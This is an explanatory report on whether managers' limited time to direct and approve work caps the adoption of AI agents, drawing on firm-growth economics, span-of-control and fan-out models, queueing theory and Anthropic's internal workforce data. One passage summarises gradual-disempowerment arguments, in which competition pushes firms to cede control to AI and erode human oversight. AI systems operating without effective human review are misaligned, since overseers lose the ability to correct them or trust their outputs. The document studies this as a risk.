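# Human Managerial Attention and Approval as a Limit on the Speed of AI Adoption

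## The claim that human attention limits how fast AI is adopted

Managerial attention is the time that people with authority have for considering, directing and checking work. Some economists and technologists argue that this time, more than the ability of AI systems, limits how fast AI takes over economic work. Their argument mainly concerns AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. A firm can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once, each of which may draft a contract or a piece of software in minutes, but it cannot copy the manager who decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result.

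Engineers who work with agents report this shortage themselves. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building a software product in which Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote every line. The team began with three engineers and merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long, and calls human time and attention the team's "one truly scarce resource". As the volume of code rose, the people testing the product became the bottleneck. OpenAI sells Codex, which is a reason to trust the estimated speed-up somewhat less, but the company has little reason to invent a testing bottleneck.

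*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models the same shortage of human attention. Several agents share one person, who answers at most one question per period, so every answer delays the other tasks in the queue.

### The argument step by step

Its proponents rarely lay the argument out in full. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes carrying out work cheap.
2. Work has economic value only once someone directs it, approves it and answers for it.
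3. The people who can do so have few hours, and training more of them takes years.
4. Firms can therefore adopt AI only at the pace at which the capacity of those people grows.

The least disputed premise of this claim is that AI makes it cheap to carry out work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI is driving the cost of "measurable execution", meaning work whose success a metric can capture, toward zero. They also cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.53% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, because tasks that depend on context and lack a clear measure of success are hard to automate. If he is right, AI's limited abilities will hold back adoption before managers run out of time, and attention will hardly matter.

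The claim depends mostly on the premise that work has no value until someone approves it. Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, explains the reasoning in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). He argues that an AI output is only a draft wherever someone is accountable for the outcome, as in law, medicine or regulated finance. The real gain is therefore the time saved in producing the draft minus a "verification tax", the time spent checking that the work is correct and does what was wanted. This tax varies a great deal. In a large study of customer support, where answers are standard and easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.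 That trial dates from early 2025 and is weak evidence of how well current agents write code, but it still fairly illustrates how people spend their time when working with AI.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models this limit mathematically. Let $E$ be the number of decisions in a task, $\nu$ the share of those decisions that the agent cannot infer from what it already knows, and $c_v$ the effort of checking each decision. A person must then spend about $\nu E$ of effort on saying what they want and at least $c_v E$ on checking the result. Both terms grow in proportion to the size of the task. Making the agent a hundred times faster reduces neither term, unless the work also becomes routine (which lowers $\nu$) or the person comes to trust the agent (which lowers $c_v$).

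Still, plenty of work has value without anyone's approval. On the OpenAI team, for example, engineers may review code changes but no longer have to, and agents do nearly all the reviewing. Lopopolo justifies this by saying that in his setting "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", and adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team with low output. The product was an internal trial version, with a few hundred users inside the company and some testers outside it. So the premise applies to work where mistakes have serious consequences and somebody has to answer for them. The strength of the whole argument depends on how much of the economy consists of such work, which is an open question.

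The premise that human capacity grows slowly has better support. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate from American data that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, though they mark their numbers as preliminary. Catalini and his co-authors add a reason to expect worse. People learn to judge work by first doing the routine version of it, so firms that hand routine work to AI stop producing the people who could later check the AI. They also describe a possible remedy in which trainees practise on simulated cases, which MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) presents as a way to compress years of experience into months. No one has yet shown that such training produces reliable checkers, so slow growth is a reasonable assumption for the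 next several years and a guess beyond that.

The conclusion may not follow even if all three premises are true, because a shortage of checkers slows adoption only if firms wait for the check. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker with limited time and attention who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and verify the result, or delegate it without verifying. When time and attention are scarce enough, the worker can't do the task by hand and may not be able to check AI's work carefully either. A worker who is poor at checking then delegates without verifying, even if they would otherwise have avoided AI. In this model, scarce attention speeds up adoption but lowers quality.

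### What a fixed factor does

Economists call an input a fixed factor if its quantity cannot rise, or rises only slowly, while other inputs grow. Land is the standard example. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) studies growth under artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any work that people do). It uses minerals and matter as examples of fixed factors and finds that they can hold back growth until the economy stagnates. In the argument about attention, the fixed factor is the people who approve things.

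Suppose that one reviewer can check ten documents a day and that each machine drafts five. With two machines, the firm drafts ten documents a day and the reviewer approves all ten. With twenty machines, the firm drafts a hundred, but the reviewer still approves only ten, and the backlog grows by ninety a day. Machines beyond the second don't increase the number of documents approved. If the reviewer instead checks one document in ten and the firm releases the rest unchecked, the human-reviewed share, the fraction of outputs that a person looks at before they take effect, falls from 100% to 10%, and the most the firm can release rises tenfold.

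| Machines | Drafts per day | Released if the reviewer checks everything | Released if the reviewer checks one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 40 | 200 | 10 | 100 |

In symbols, with $m$ machines and a human-reviewed share $h$, daily output is the smaller of $5m$ and $10/h$. The example deliberately assumes that no amount of extra machine work can make up for a missing check. In real production, one input can often partly replace another. Economists measure how easily this happens with the elasticity of substitution, and a scarce input becomes a bottleneck only where that elasticity is below 1.

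### Time, authority, trust and accountability

"Attention" in this debate covers four different shortages, and they do not behave alike.

The reviewer in the example lacks time, since an hour spent on one document cannot be spent on the others. Catalini and his colleagues point out that a manager may be perfectly able to judge one agent's work and still fail with a hundred agents running at once, because there is too much work to review in the time available. Better organisation lets a reviewer get more done in the same hours. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends, for instance, that agents keep working after they pose a question and withdraw it if they find the answer themselves.

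Sign-off authority is the recognised right to approve a decision so that it takes effect, and it exists because somebody grants it. A company can double its number of approvers with a memo, without training anyone, though it may choose the wrong people. But a memo can't make approvers attend to the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes the right to decide from effective control over decisions, and lists overload among the things that move control to subordinates. When an approver is overloaded, the agents effectively make the decisions, even though the approver keeps the formal right to decide.

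Trust in an AI system accumulates with experience. A manager who has watched a system handle a thousand refunds correctly can check the next thousand more lightly, and relying on that record does not use it up. However, building trust takes time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* treats the experience needed to calibrate trust as growing in proportion to the size of the work, so managers have to do the checking that trust would save before they can rely on the system.

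Accountability differs from the other three because one party can bear it for many decisions at once. An insurer answers for thousands of policies without watching the drivers, and a company director answers for transactions that no director has read. The limit is how much loss a party is willing and able to absorb. Catalini and colleagues treat this as a separate bottleneck and expect firms to earn large returns by insuring the outcomes of AI work. Anthony Moisant, chief information officer of the job site Indeed, told IT Brew, in *AI observability needs humans in the loop in order to excel*, that he does not expect a world "where accountability gets shifted to AI". He may well be right, but a human can answer for many results without looking at each one.

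The remedy depends on which of these is short. More reviewers, or faster ones, relieve a shortage of time. If trust is missing, the same spending adds little beyond a longer record, and if no one will accept the liability, the firm needs a contract or an insurance policy. Writers who call all of these shortages "human bandwidth" tend to apply the remedy for one to the rest.

### Delay, cap and chosen limit

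People also draw three different conclusions from the argument, often without noticing that they have moved from one to another.

The mildest version of the claim is that AI spreads more slowly than its abilities would allow. If the firm with twenty machines insists on checking everything, and its reviewers' combined capacity grows by 5% a year, it needs about 47 years to reach a hundred approved documents a day. If better tools raise that capacity by 50% a year, it needs fewer than six. In both cases, the shortage of review capacity delays adoption but does not prevent it. Jones (2026) reasons in the same way about the whole economy in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He observes that computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert, and he argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of such weak links.

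The claim that attention caps output is much stronger, because it means that output can never exceed some level, however much AI is added. In the example, this requires that the reviewers' capacity permanently stop growing and that the checking rule never change. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a related condition for an economy with unlimited computing power. Human labour persists there if at least one essential task remains impossible to automate at any price. The tasks it considers are physical. Approval would meet the condition only if a machine's approval never counted, however good the machine's judgment. Even a lasting need for people does not by itself cap output, since output may keep rising while the work that only people can do becomes ever more expensive.

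The remaining limit is one that people choose, by deciding what share of AI's work humans must approve. They can raise that share as well as lower it. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents either let some changes to live systems go ahead on automated checks alone or were building toward that within a year. In August the figure was 56%. The size of this 19-point fall means little, because the mix of respondents may have changed, but a fall does not fit the idea that firms steadily loosen their controls as agents improve. Law can impose the same kind of limit on everyone at once, and growth models tend to leave this out. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, omits rules that would keep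 machines out of certain occupations, and gives lawyers and judges as examples.

### Who holds what

Catalini, Hui and Wu make the strongest case for attention as the constraint. In their model, "human verification bandwidth" limits growth because only the work that people can afford to verify adds real value. They predict that firms will deploy unverified agents because each firm gains by doing so, although readers often take the model to mean that firms will wait for people to check the work. Measured activity then rises while hidden errors build up. In their account, verification limits the value of the output, and adoption may outpace verification.

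Other economists expect the human step to disappear from everything that growth depends on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand (or become enormously valuable) if output is to keep growing, and supplementary work, which growth can do without. He shows that with enough computing power, the economy automates all bottleneck work. He counts decision making as bottleneck work, so machines end up doing it, and judicial work as supplementary, so a shortage of human judges would not hold back growth. The result depends heavily on his assumption that AI systems need no human input or guidance, which proponents of the attention argument deny. Restrepo does respond to one version of their objection, that only people can offer a human touch, by arguing that a sufficiently capable system would win patients over anyway. That works for patients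 who are free to choose, but not obviously where a rule requires a licensed doctor's signature, since improving the system does not change who has to sign.

A third group expects competition to remove the human step even if nobody wants that. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies which keep strict human oversight will fall behind those that cede control to AI. They also stress that human expertise takes years to train, while firms can copy AI for the cost of computing power. The earlier premise about slow training here supports the opposite conclusion, because the longer people take to train, the more reason a firm has to stop depending on them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that replacing human managers will come to seem inevitable, since refusing would bring immediate economic disadvantage. According to *Policy myopia as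 a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), institutions that regard human judgment as an expensive bottleneck "rationally optimize it away", and people then lose the skill to take it back.

These last three works argue from incentives and include no measurements of firms giving up review. Their prediction is still easy to distinguish from the claim that attention slows adoption. If firms wait for their reviewers, finished work should pile up unapproved while agents sit idle. If competition pushes them to give up review, the queues should stay short while the share of work reviewed by humans falls.

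## How managers' limited time restricted firms before AI

Economists have studied the shortage of managers' time since at least the 1950s. They have explained why a firm's managers limit how quickly it can grow, how a chain of command lets a few experts guide many people, and why some owners keep decisions to themselves even when they have no time to make them. Firms generally grew past this limit by delegating decisions without requiring approval for each one. They did so where owners trusted the people they delegated to or could hold them accountable.

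### Penrose's limit on the rate of growth

The economist Edith Penrose argued in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) that a firm's existing managers necessarily limit how fast it can expand. A firm can hire talented people, but they can gain experience of working in that firm with those colleagues only on the job, and the existing managers have to recruit and instruct them while also running the business. In *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach*, Mahoney (2009) restates her argument that a firm's current managers determine how many new ones it can absorb, and that a firm becomes less efficient if it expands faster than its people can learn to work together.

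The need for existing managers to train new ones limits how fast a firm can grow, but not its final size. Suppose a firm has ten managers, and each can bring one newcomer up to standard every four years. The number of managers can then grow by at most about 25% a year. Because newcomers go on to train others, growth at that rate gives the firm 93 managers after ten years and about 870 after twenty. Penrose also expected that as managers finished planning one expansion, they would have time to work on the next. If human approval limits AI adoption in the same way, it slows adoption without limiting how far it can eventually go.

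A firm can copy an AI agent together with its instructions and records, so managers spend less time training additional agents than they spent training new managers.

Penrose predicted that a firm that grows fast in one period will grow more slowly in the next, because its managers are still absorbing the last expansion. Economists call this the Penrose effect. Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues (2026), in *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory*, tested for it in the employment records of 144,705 Dutch firms from 2011 to 2019. They repeated the method of a 2011 study of 11,525 Swedish firms, which relates each firm's growth in staff, excluding staff gained through takeovers, to its growth in the previous year. A Dutch firm that grew ten percentage points faster than usual in one year grew about 4.4 points slower in the next (a coefficient of −0.440), while a Swedish firm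 grew about one point slower (−0.096). The effect also appeared in the fastest-growing Dutch firms, those that expanded by at least 20% a year over three years.

These numbers fit Penrose's prediction, but they are weak evidence that managers are the cause. Neither team measured managers' time. The Swedish study's own theory includes another explanation, that a fast-growing firm uses up its easiest opportunities and settles into narrow routines. The method may also exaggerate the effect. It compares each firm with its own average, and when a firm appears in only a few years, one unusually good year raises that average and makes the other years look poor. The Dutch firms appear in about four years each and the Swedish firms in about nine, so this bias may explain part of the gap between the two countries.

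Studies of the managers themselves support Penrose more directly, though they are smaller. *The dynamics of Japanese firm growth in U.S. Industries* reports that Japanese companies were better able to keep growing in the United States when they sent more of their own managers there and had more experience at home. In a sample of Taiwanese manufacturers, *Reinvestigating Penrose's growth theory through the lens of upper echelons theory* (2018) found that the effect Penrose described was more likely where the top managers had similar education, functions and length of service.

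Takeovers offer another test, because a firm that buys a rival also gains a team of managers who already know how to work together. In Sweden, firms' internal growth was faster in the year after a takeover. In the Netherlands, takeovers slightly slowed internal growth at first and raised it only two to four years later. The initial slowdown was much stronger in small firms, which usually have little experience of integrating another company. So even a firm that buys experienced managers may wait a couple of years before they add to its capacity.

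### Lucas's span of control

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, asked a different question: why one manager doesn't run everything. In his model, people differ in managerial talent, and the economy divides them into managers and employees. A firm consists of one manager and the labour and capital under that manager's control. Its output is

$$y = x \cdot g(f(n, k)),$$

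where $x$ is the manager's talent, $n$ is labour, $k$ is capital and $f$ combines the two. Doubling both labour and capital doubles $f$, but the function $g$ rises more and more slowly. This slowing represents the manager's span of control, the number of workers that one person supervises. Each added worker gets a thinner share of the manager's attention, so each adds less output than the one before.

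A simplified version leaves out capital and sets $y = x n^{0.8}$ (the exponent is only an illustration). With this formula, doubling the staff raises output by 74%. A thousand times the staff produces about 250 times the output, so output per worker falls to a quarter of what it was. Output never stops rising, however. The firm stops hiring only when another worker would add less than the wage $w$, which happens at

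$$n = \left(\frac{0.8\,x}{w}\right)^{5}.$$

In this model, a manager with 10% more talent runs a firm 61% larger. If the wage halves while everything else stays the same, the firm employs 32 times as many workers and produces 16 times as much. If AI agents could do the workers' jobs at an ever lower price, each manager in the model would run an ever larger firm. The manager's limited attention would make each additional agent add less output, but it would not cap the firm's size.

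This conclusion depends on the shape of $g$. The economist Luis Garicano, in an online explanation of the model, points out that only a power function like the one above fits Gibrat's law, the observation that firms' growth rates do not depend on their size. That is a good reason to use it for firms staffed by people, at the sizes economists have observed, but little reason to use it for a manager with a million agents. If $g$ levelled off completely, as it does for the reviewer in the previous section who can check only ten documents a day, the model would have a hard ceiling.

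How much a manager's limited time restricts a firm probably depends on what the manager does. *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings* (Rosen, 1982) models talent as passing down a chain of command, so that a better person at the top raises the productivity of everyone below and runs a more than proportionately larger firm. This fits direction well, because a good decision about which product to build takes the same number of hours whether ten people or ten thousand carry it out. Checking work takes longer the more of it there is. The argument that managers' attention is a bottleneck is therefore stronger for checking than for direction.

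### Passing exceptions up the hierarchy

Lucas assumed that managers' attention gets spread thin but did not explain how. Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) explained it by modelling the time experts spend answering questions. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) uses a two-layer version of his model. Each worker has one unit of time and takes on one task, which involves a problem of unknown difficulty between 0 and 1. A worker with knowledge $z$ can solve any problem up to difficulty $z$, so $z$ is also the share of problems the worker can solve alone. Workers who get stuck ask a more knowledgeable person, called the solver. Each request takes a fraction $h$ of the solver's time, even if the solver does not know the answer.

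A worker asks for help with probability $1 - z$, so $n$ workers use up $h \cdot n \cdot (1 - z)$ of the solver's time. The solver is fully occupied when this equals 1, which gives a span of control of

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}.$$

Suppose each request for help takes a tenth of the solver's time. If workers solve half of their problems alone, one solver can support twenty of them. The twenty would finish ten tasks without help and nineteen with a solver who can handle 95% of all problems.

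Adding layers of management lets the expert support even more workers. Suppose a middle manager who can solve 80% of problems sees the requests from those twenty workers first. Only four of the original twenty problems then reach the expert, who has time for ten and so can support fifty workers instead of twenty. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, described this arrangement in 1924, when he wrote that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions.

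The table shows how the span grows as workers become more capable, again with $h = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, a solver who can solve every problem.

| Share of problems a worker solves alone | Workers per solver | Tasks they finish without help | Tasks the solver adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |

The solver has time to answer only ten requests, so the solver always adds ten tasks. More capable workers each need less help, so the same ten answers support a larger team.

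The model assumes that workers know when they are stuck and that an unsolved problem loses the firm only the output of that task. These assumptions may not hold for AI agents. An agent that does not notice its mistake will not pass the problem up, and the mistake may do damage. If the solver therefore has to check every task, and each check takes as long as answering a question, the span is $1/h$, or ten workers, in every row of the table, so better agents would not increase the number that one person can supervise.

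### When AI fills a place in the hierarchy

In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI can replace either the worker or the solver. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and one unit of computing power runs one agent. Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is so plentiful that human time is the scarce input whenever people and AI work together. Most agents therefore work without human help, solving the problems they can and failing at the rest. The scarcity of human time limits how many agents get help but doesn't cap total output, because agents working alone still produce something.

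The effect on people depends on how capable the AI agents are. If the agents know about as much as the people who were workers before AI, they take over routine work, and some of the human workers become solvers. The most knowledgeable people then support AI agents, and the people who remain workers rely on less knowledgeable solvers, so their productivity falls. If the agents instead know as much as the former solvers, they answer questions for the least knowledgeable workers, and some of the human solvers move to routine work.

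A more capable AI also lets each person support more agents. In Ide and Talamàs's example, each request takes half of a solver's time. By the span formula, one person can support about 3.5 agents that solve 42.5% of problems, or about 13 agents that solve 85%. Their wage formula gives the most knowledgeable person $1/h$, or two units of output, in both cases. As the table shows, better agents need help less often, so the expert supports more of them but adds less to each. The expert's time becomes more valuable only if they can answer requests faster. If the AI can solve every problem, the expert's advantage disappears and the most knowledgeable people are worse off than before AI.

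The model also covers AI that can only advise people, either for technical reasons or because of a limit people choose, such as a regulation that forbids it to work alone. The least knowledgeable people then gain the most, since AI helps them without competing for their jobs. But some computing power goes unused, and total output is strictly lower than when AI may work alone.

Ide and Talamàs cite some early evidence of this kind of reorganisation, though they call it anecdotal. In the investment banks studied, junior analysts have become more distant from senior partners as AI takes over tasks that juniors used to do.

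In these models, knowledge runs along a single scale, so the more knowledgeable solver can do everything the worker can. This simplification favours the human at the top. *The Turing Valley* (2024) instead gives knowledge two dimensions, so a person may be better at one part of a problem and the AI at another. Together they can then solve problems that neither could solve alone. This makes human attention more valuable, but a supervisor may be unable to judge the part of the work where the AI knows more.

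### How chief executives spend their hours

Time is scarcest at the top of large companies. In *How CEOs Manage Time* (2018), Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria reported on 27 chief executives whose assistants recorded what they did in 15-minute blocks, day and night, for 13 weeks. The executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in about 37 meetings. Their companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion.

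Nearly everything a large company does goes ahead without its chief executive's approval. An executive who spent 62.5 hours a week making only ten-minute decisions would make 375 a week, or 18,750 in a fifty-week year. In a company with $13.1 billion in revenue, each decision would have to cover about $700,000 of that revenue. The true number of decisions is much smaller, because executives spend most of their hours in meetings.

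For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Oriana Bandiera, Stephen Hansen, Andrea Prat and Raffaella Sadun collected a week of diaries from 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, covering about 50 working hours each. They used an algorithm to place the executives on a scale from "managers" to "leaders". Managers spent more time visiting plants and meeting people one to one, while leaders spent more time with other senior executives and in meetings that brought several departments together. Firms run by leaders were more productive and more profitable on average.

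The result is a correlation, and a firm's success may be what allows its chief executive to stay out of the plants. The paper does not recommend the leaders' style for every firm. It argues that some firms do better with a hands-on manager, and that some firms that need a leader go without one because leaders are scarce. Still, the pattern fits the models of hierarchy, in which the person at the top contributes most by leaving routine work to others.

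### Owners who would not delegate

Garicano's model assumes that workers always do their honest best, but real owners have to worry that a manager will steal, so delegation requires more than a well-designed hierarchy. The clearest evidence of how this worry affects firms comes from *Does Management Matter?* (2013), a field experiment by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues on 17 Indian textile firms with about 300 employees each. An international consulting firm assessed the management of all the plants, then spent four months helping a randomly chosen group put its recommendations into practice. The control plants got only the initial assessment.

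Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. A 2011 version of the study put the productivity gain at 11%, so the exact figure is uncertain, as expected with so few firms. The Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000 per plant. At the commercial price, the consulting would have cost about $250,000 and paid for itself within a year.

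Bloom and his co-authors concluded that the firms had not adopted such profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information about them. They argued that limits on managers' time had kept better-run competitors from expanding and driving these firms out of business. The owners gave every senior post to a family member because they feared that outside managers would steal from them and did not expect the courts to help much if that happened. A firm could therefore grow only as far as the family could supply relatives to run it. The number of male relatives predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

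The consulting changed this somewhat. Bloom and colleagues found that treated firms delegated more decisions because better records let owners see what their plant managers were doing. The owners had no more time than before and the plant managers were no more honest, but problems had become easier to detect. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), by Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and Roberts, found that nine years later the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. Managers leaving and directors lacking time were two of the most common explanations.

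*Lack of Selection and Limits to Delegation* (2021), by Ufuk Akcigit, Harun Alp and Michael Peters, estimates how much a whole economy loses from reluctance to delegate. In their model, each owner has a fixed amount of time to run the business, so each operation gets less of it as the firm grows. Owners can hire outside managers to make up for this, but how much those managers contribute depends on how well delegation works in that country, for example on whether courts enforce contracts. Where delegation works badly, owners expect growth to overstretch them, so they keep their firms small. Inefficient firms then survive because few efficient ones expand enough to replace them.

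The model was fitted to data on American and Indian plants, and the results of the Indian experiment were used to estimate how much managers matter. In the model, poor conditions for delegation explain 11% of the difference in income per person between the two countries. This is a substantial share for a single cause, but the estimate is uncertain because it depends on the model and on an experiment with 17 firms.

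According to the model, the same conditions would do considerably more harm in the United States than in India, because American firms are larger on average and large firms depend more on managers other than the owner. If this carries over to AI, the loss from being unable to delegate will grow with the number of agents a firm could use. If the owner insists on approving everything, a firm with five agents loses little, but a firm that could run five thousand loses most of the work they could do.

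## How many AI agents one person can supervise

An owner who insists on approving everything can still run several AI agents at once, because each agent works alone for a while before it needs a decision. About two decades ago, researchers studying the remote control of robots developed a formula for how many machines one person can handle, and it also applies to AI agents. It gives anywhere from a handful of agents to several dozen, depending on how long the person needs to check each piece of finished work.

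### A formula from robot control

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully while its operator ignores it. A robot's attention demand is the share of the operator's attention it takes up, and fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once.

Let $N$ be the minutes that an agent works unattended and $I$ the minutes of human time it needs at each stop. One full cycle lasts $N + I$ minutes, and the agent takes up the person's attention for $I$ of them. Its attention demand is therefore $I/(N+I)$, and a person who does nothing else can supervise

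$$\frac{N + I}{I} = 1 + \frac{N}{I}$$

agents. If each agent works for 30 minutes and then needs 5, the person can go round seven of them, and the first stops again just as the person finishes with the seventh.

| Time unattended | Human time per stop | Agents per person | Human time per hour of agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 | 10 minutes |
| 8 hours | 10 minutes | 49 | 1¼ minutes |
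| 8 hours | 80 minutes | 7 | 10 minutes |

Longer-running agents let one person supervise more of them only if checking time grows more slowly than running time. If eight hours of work take sixteen times as long to check as half an hour of work, the number of agents per person stays the same. Suppose that an agent works for $N$ minutes between stops, and that each stop takes a person a fixed $a$ minutes plus a fraction $c$ of the time the agent has worked. The number of agents per person is then $1 + N/(a + cN)$, which cannot exceed $1 + 1/c$ however long the agents run. If each hour of work adds ten minutes of checking, $c$ is one sixth and the limit is seven agents. If checking time does not grow with the work, there is no limit. *The Novelty Bottleneck* assumes that checking time grows in proportion to the task, which is reasonable for a legal brief that someone must read from beginning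 to end, but much less so for work that a machine can check.

The number of agents one person can supervise is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. If a faster model did the eight-hour job in 48 minutes and checking it still took 80 minutes, the formula would give 1.6 agents per person instead of seven, but the person would approve six jobs in an eight-hour day either way.

Doubling the time an agent works alone ($N$) has the same effect as halving the human time per stop ($I$), since only the ratio $N/I$ matters. A software practitioner's essay, *the human is the new bottleneck*, applies the robotics terms to AI agents and suggests ways to do both. An agent can work alone for longer if it asks one precise question before it starts instead of several vague ones afterwards. It can shorten each stop by handing over a summary that a person can judge in ten seconds. This works only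 if the summary is accurate, which a supervisor can't tell from the summary alone.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, separate how long a robot can act before it needs a new command from how long its operator is willing to leave it alone. For AI agents, the two can differ a great deal. An agent may be able to process refunds all day, while a manager who has used it for a week checks it every hour. In that case $N$ is one hour, and it rises only as the manager gains experience and checks less often. Early results from Anthropic (2025) suggest that agents were also becoming able to do more on their own. Its coding agent, Claude Code, took about 20 actions before it needed a person, up from about 10.

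The formula gives an upper limit. It assumes that the agents stop at evenly spaced moments and that the person switches between them without losing time, never rests and has no other duties. Someone who spends half the day in meetings can supervise half as many agents. Later robotics research added waiting times and the time lost switching between machines. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that accounts more fully for the human operator, and reports that it predicts more accurately than the common models based on neglect time.

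### Requests waiting in line

Agents do not take turns politely. Several may stop within a minute of one another, and the person may then have nothing to do for a quarter of an hour. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes what this does to the time that an agent waits for an answer. If a reviewer can handle $\mu$ requests an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from request to answer is

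$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

hours, including the time the reviewer spends on the request itself. For a reviewer who can handle ten requests an hour, or one every six minutes, this gives:

| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
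| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |

Going from eight requests an hour to nine and a half adds less than a fifth to the reviewer's workload but makes every agent wait four times as long. A company that orders its staff to use more AI without giving reviewers more time moves the reviewers down this table.

These figures assume that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, that one reviewer answers them in order, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which some requests take much longer than others. If every request took exactly six minutes, the waits would be shorter, about 18 minutes at eight requests an hour and a little over an hour at nine and a half. Two reviewers sharing one line of sixteen requests an hour would also answer faster, in about 17 minutes on average instead of 30, because one is often free when the other is stuck on a long case.

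The table also assumes that requests keep coming however long the line gets, but an agent that stops work until it hears back sends no new requests while it waits, which limits the line's length. If the seven agents from the formula each work for an average of 30 minutes and then need an average of 5 minutes of the person's time, with both times varying at random, each request takes about 13 minutes to get an answer, including 8 in the line. The agents together finish about 19% less work than the formula predicts, even though the person is idle 19% of the time. Three more agents would fill most of that idle time and increase the amount of finished work by about 17%, but the average time to an answer would rise to 22 minutes.

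Whether those three extra agents make sense depends on how much is lost while an agent waits. If almost nothing is lost, a firm should run more agents than the formula allows, so that the person always has something to review. If other work depends on the answer, or the answer becomes outdated, the firm should run fewer.

Switching between jobs also takes up the reviewer's time. *The Orchestration Tax is You*, an essay for programmers, recommends letting finished work build up and reviewing four agents in one sitting, because returning to each one cold takes extra time. If getting back into reviewing takes five minutes and each check takes another five, four separate reviews take 40 minutes and a single sitting takes 25. The essay does not extend this advice to hard problems, such as an obscure bug or the design of a system, where most of the work is judgment. It warns that running several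 of these at once makes all of them come out worse.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The most detailed measurements of people supervising AI agents come from Anthropic, which sells such agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports how AI had changed work there. Two of its four authors are economists at Anthropic, one is a professor at MIT Sloan and one is a data scientist at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, lists the report's sources: employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards for job applicants and 17 long interviews with employees.

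In a comparison of hours worked, the agents' total passed the employees' for the first time in March 2026. The total included both interactive agents, which an employee directs, and autonomous agents, which run without anyone taking part. By August, the interactive agents alone worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts the ratio in the research departments at 19 to 1.

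These ratios limit how much supervision an agent can have received. If agents work six hours for each employee hour, an hour of agent work gets at most ten minutes of human attention on average, even if employees do nothing but supervise. In research, the maximum is about three minutes. Good supervision may take more time than people gave their agents.

#### What the 80% figure measures

The study's most widely quoted finding is that agents spent about 80% of their time waiting for people, but press accounts describe the figure in two incompatible ways. The summary line of the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input, which would not show how long the delays were. The body of the article says that agents waited for 80% of the elapsed time in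 sessions, and Financial Express, 华尔街见闻 and BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* also describe a share of session time. So in an average hour of an interactive session, the agent worked for about 12 minutes and waited for a person for about 48. The figure excludes autonomous agents and is not a share of anyone's working day.

Elapsed waiting time is weak evidence that attention is scarce, because it includes hours when people are asleep. An agent that finishes at 6 p.m. and gets its next instruction at 9 a.m. the next day has waited 15 hours while its user was off work. A 40-hour week leaves 128 of the week's 168 hours outside working time, so a session left open all week would be idle about 76% of the time even if its user answered every request immediately while at work. If the 80% figure includes nights and weekends, it may mostly reflect time outside working hours.

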